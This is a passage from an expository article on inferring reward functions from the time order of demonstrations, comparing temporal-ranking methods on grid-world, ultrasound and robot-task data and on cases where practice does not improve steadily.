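Handling setbacks requires the second assumption. Suppose a scan shows two blank images, the target, two more blanks and then the target twice. The target comes later in ten of the 12 pairs that contain a blank and a target. If all blank images must have one reward and all target images another, the best fit makes the target's reward higher by $\log(10/2)=1.6$. The two pairs in which the blank comes later reduce this difference but do not reverse it. If every image could have its own reward, the model could reproduce the whole sequence and rate the second pair of blanks above the first target image.

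Burke and colleagues saw something like this when they trained their network only to rank the images. They normally trained it to reconstruct the images too, which discouraged it from relying on insignificant details. Without that constraint, the learned reward rose almost steadily with time and agreed with human ratings no better than a method that assumes linear progress.

The first experiment compared three methods in a simple grid world, using five demonstrations for each of 100 layouts. When the demonstrator went straight to the goal, temporal ranking had an average return of 9.5, about the same as the standard maximum entropy method (9.6), while the linear method averaged 7.4. When the demonstrator had to explore, temporal ranking averaged 7.4, maximum entropy 3.3 and the linear method 2.8.

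The ultrasound task used ten human demonstrations and 15 trials per method. The final images had an average rating of 0.25 with temporal ranking and 0.12 with maximum entropy, on a scale derived from 5,000 human comparisons. The training labels came from the order of images in the scans, but the test used human judgements, so it could show whether later images were better.

In such a scan, the sonographer continues until she has a good image, so the demonstration usually ends in success, but Alice's practice can end during a slump. Similar images also recur many times within a scan, so their early and late positions average out, whereas a player may try a new opening only once.

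Follow-up work found further problems. *Intelligent Robotic Sonographer* (2023) warns that time-based comparisons are biased if they ignore information about the demonstrations as a whole, and its method filters out abnormal demonstrations. *Rank2Reward* finds that a policy trained only to increase the ranking score can exploit errors in that score, so the method also keeps the policy close to the demonstrated behaviour.

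*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark of 3,156 recorded attempts by a robot to handle parcels or to scan and store medicine bottles. People labelled the stages of each attempt and the frames in which a setback occurred, such as a dropped bottle. The robot eventually completed the task in all 263 attempts that contained errors.

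Their training target rises steadily within each stage but falls during a labelled error. If the target has reached 0.4 by rising 0.01 per frame, a 20-frame error lowers it to 0.2. It then rises at the rate needed to reach the stage's final value when the stage ends. The rate of decline is a convention and does not measure how much work the error undid.

Wang and colleagues also criticise a common test that compares predicted progress with the order of the frames. An estimator that correctly recognises a setback scores worse on this test than one that ignores the setback. Bob would make the same mistake if he judged his reward function by how well it predicted the dates of Alice's games.

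The REMORA estimator keeps a memory of earlier images and predicts a probability for each level of progress. When several levels are plausible, it chooses the one closest to its last estimate. On the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test attempts contained mistakes, this method had an average error of 0.033, compared with 0.060 for taking the median. On the parcel task, where only one of 196 test attempts contained a mistake, taking the median was slightly better.

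SARM, an earlier method trained on the same targets, had an average error of 0.035 on the bottle task and ordered the frames slightly better than REMORA. Much of the ability to follow setbacks may therefore come from the human labels, which both methods used.

### What the models leave unsolved

The table gives a judgement of how well each approach handles the main ways practice departs from steady improvement. "Noisy copies" refers to D-REX and SSRR. The fatigue column assumes that Bob knows when Alice rested.

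| Departure | Flip rate or pair weights | Minimum gap | Rising curve | Fatigue model | Noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Absorbed | Absorbed | Absorbed | Absorbed | Absorbed |
| Plateau, habits constant | Absorbed | Partly | Absorbed | Absorbed | Partly |
| One exploratory attempt | Partly | Not | Partly | Not | Absorbed |
| Dip before a gain | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not | Absorbed |
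| Fatigue within sessions | Not | Partly | Partly | Absorbed | Partly |
| Lasting late regression | Not | Not | Not | Not | Partly |
| Habit that grows with practice | Not | Not | Not | Not | Not |

The last row is the hardest because the wrong goal explains the labels at least as well as the right one. In the earlier example of a tiring evening, rewarding slowness put all 15 pairs of games in date order, including the four for which that order was wrong. No label contradicts the fitted reward function, so if Bob also estimated the flip rate, he would get zero. If he gave each pair its own weight instead, every weight would stay at 1.

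Bob could use a richer model in which slowness causes wrong labels. That model would allow the correct explanation, in which Alice cares only about quality and the dates give wrong labels whenever she is tired. But it would also allow the explanation that she likes to play slowly and all the labels are right, which predicts exactly the same labels.

A few true comparisons could decide between these explanations. Suppose Bob can ask Alice's grandfather whether her fourth game that evening (quality 3, slowness 0) or her sixth (quality 1, slowness 2) was better. If only quality counts, the fourth scores higher, 3 to 1. If slowness counts twice as much as quality, the sixth scores higher, 5 to 3. If the grandfather is right 90 per cent of the time and picks the fourth, his answer multiplies the odds of the first explanation over the second by nine. Three such answers with independent errors multiply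 the odds by 729.

The choice of pairs matters more than their number. Bob would learn nothing by asking about the first and second games, since both explanations favour the second. For a plateau, he needs a judge who is allowed to answer "no difference". If the grandfather sees no difference between a game with no taps and a later one with many, tapping is probably irrelevant. If several habits change together, Bob needs several comparisons, chosen so that the habits do not always differ in the same way.

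Bob should fit several reward functions, with and without the suspicious features, and use these true comparisons to choose between them, rather than simply add the comparisons to the date labels. Adding three judgements that the fourth game was better than the sixth would reduce the first-step error from 55 to 25 degrees, but in a longer record the date labels would outnumber them and leave them little effect.

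Other information can serve the same purpose if it separates the habit from the passage of time. Bob could watch several people who share Alice's goal but have different habits, or see whether she still taps when a game matters to her.
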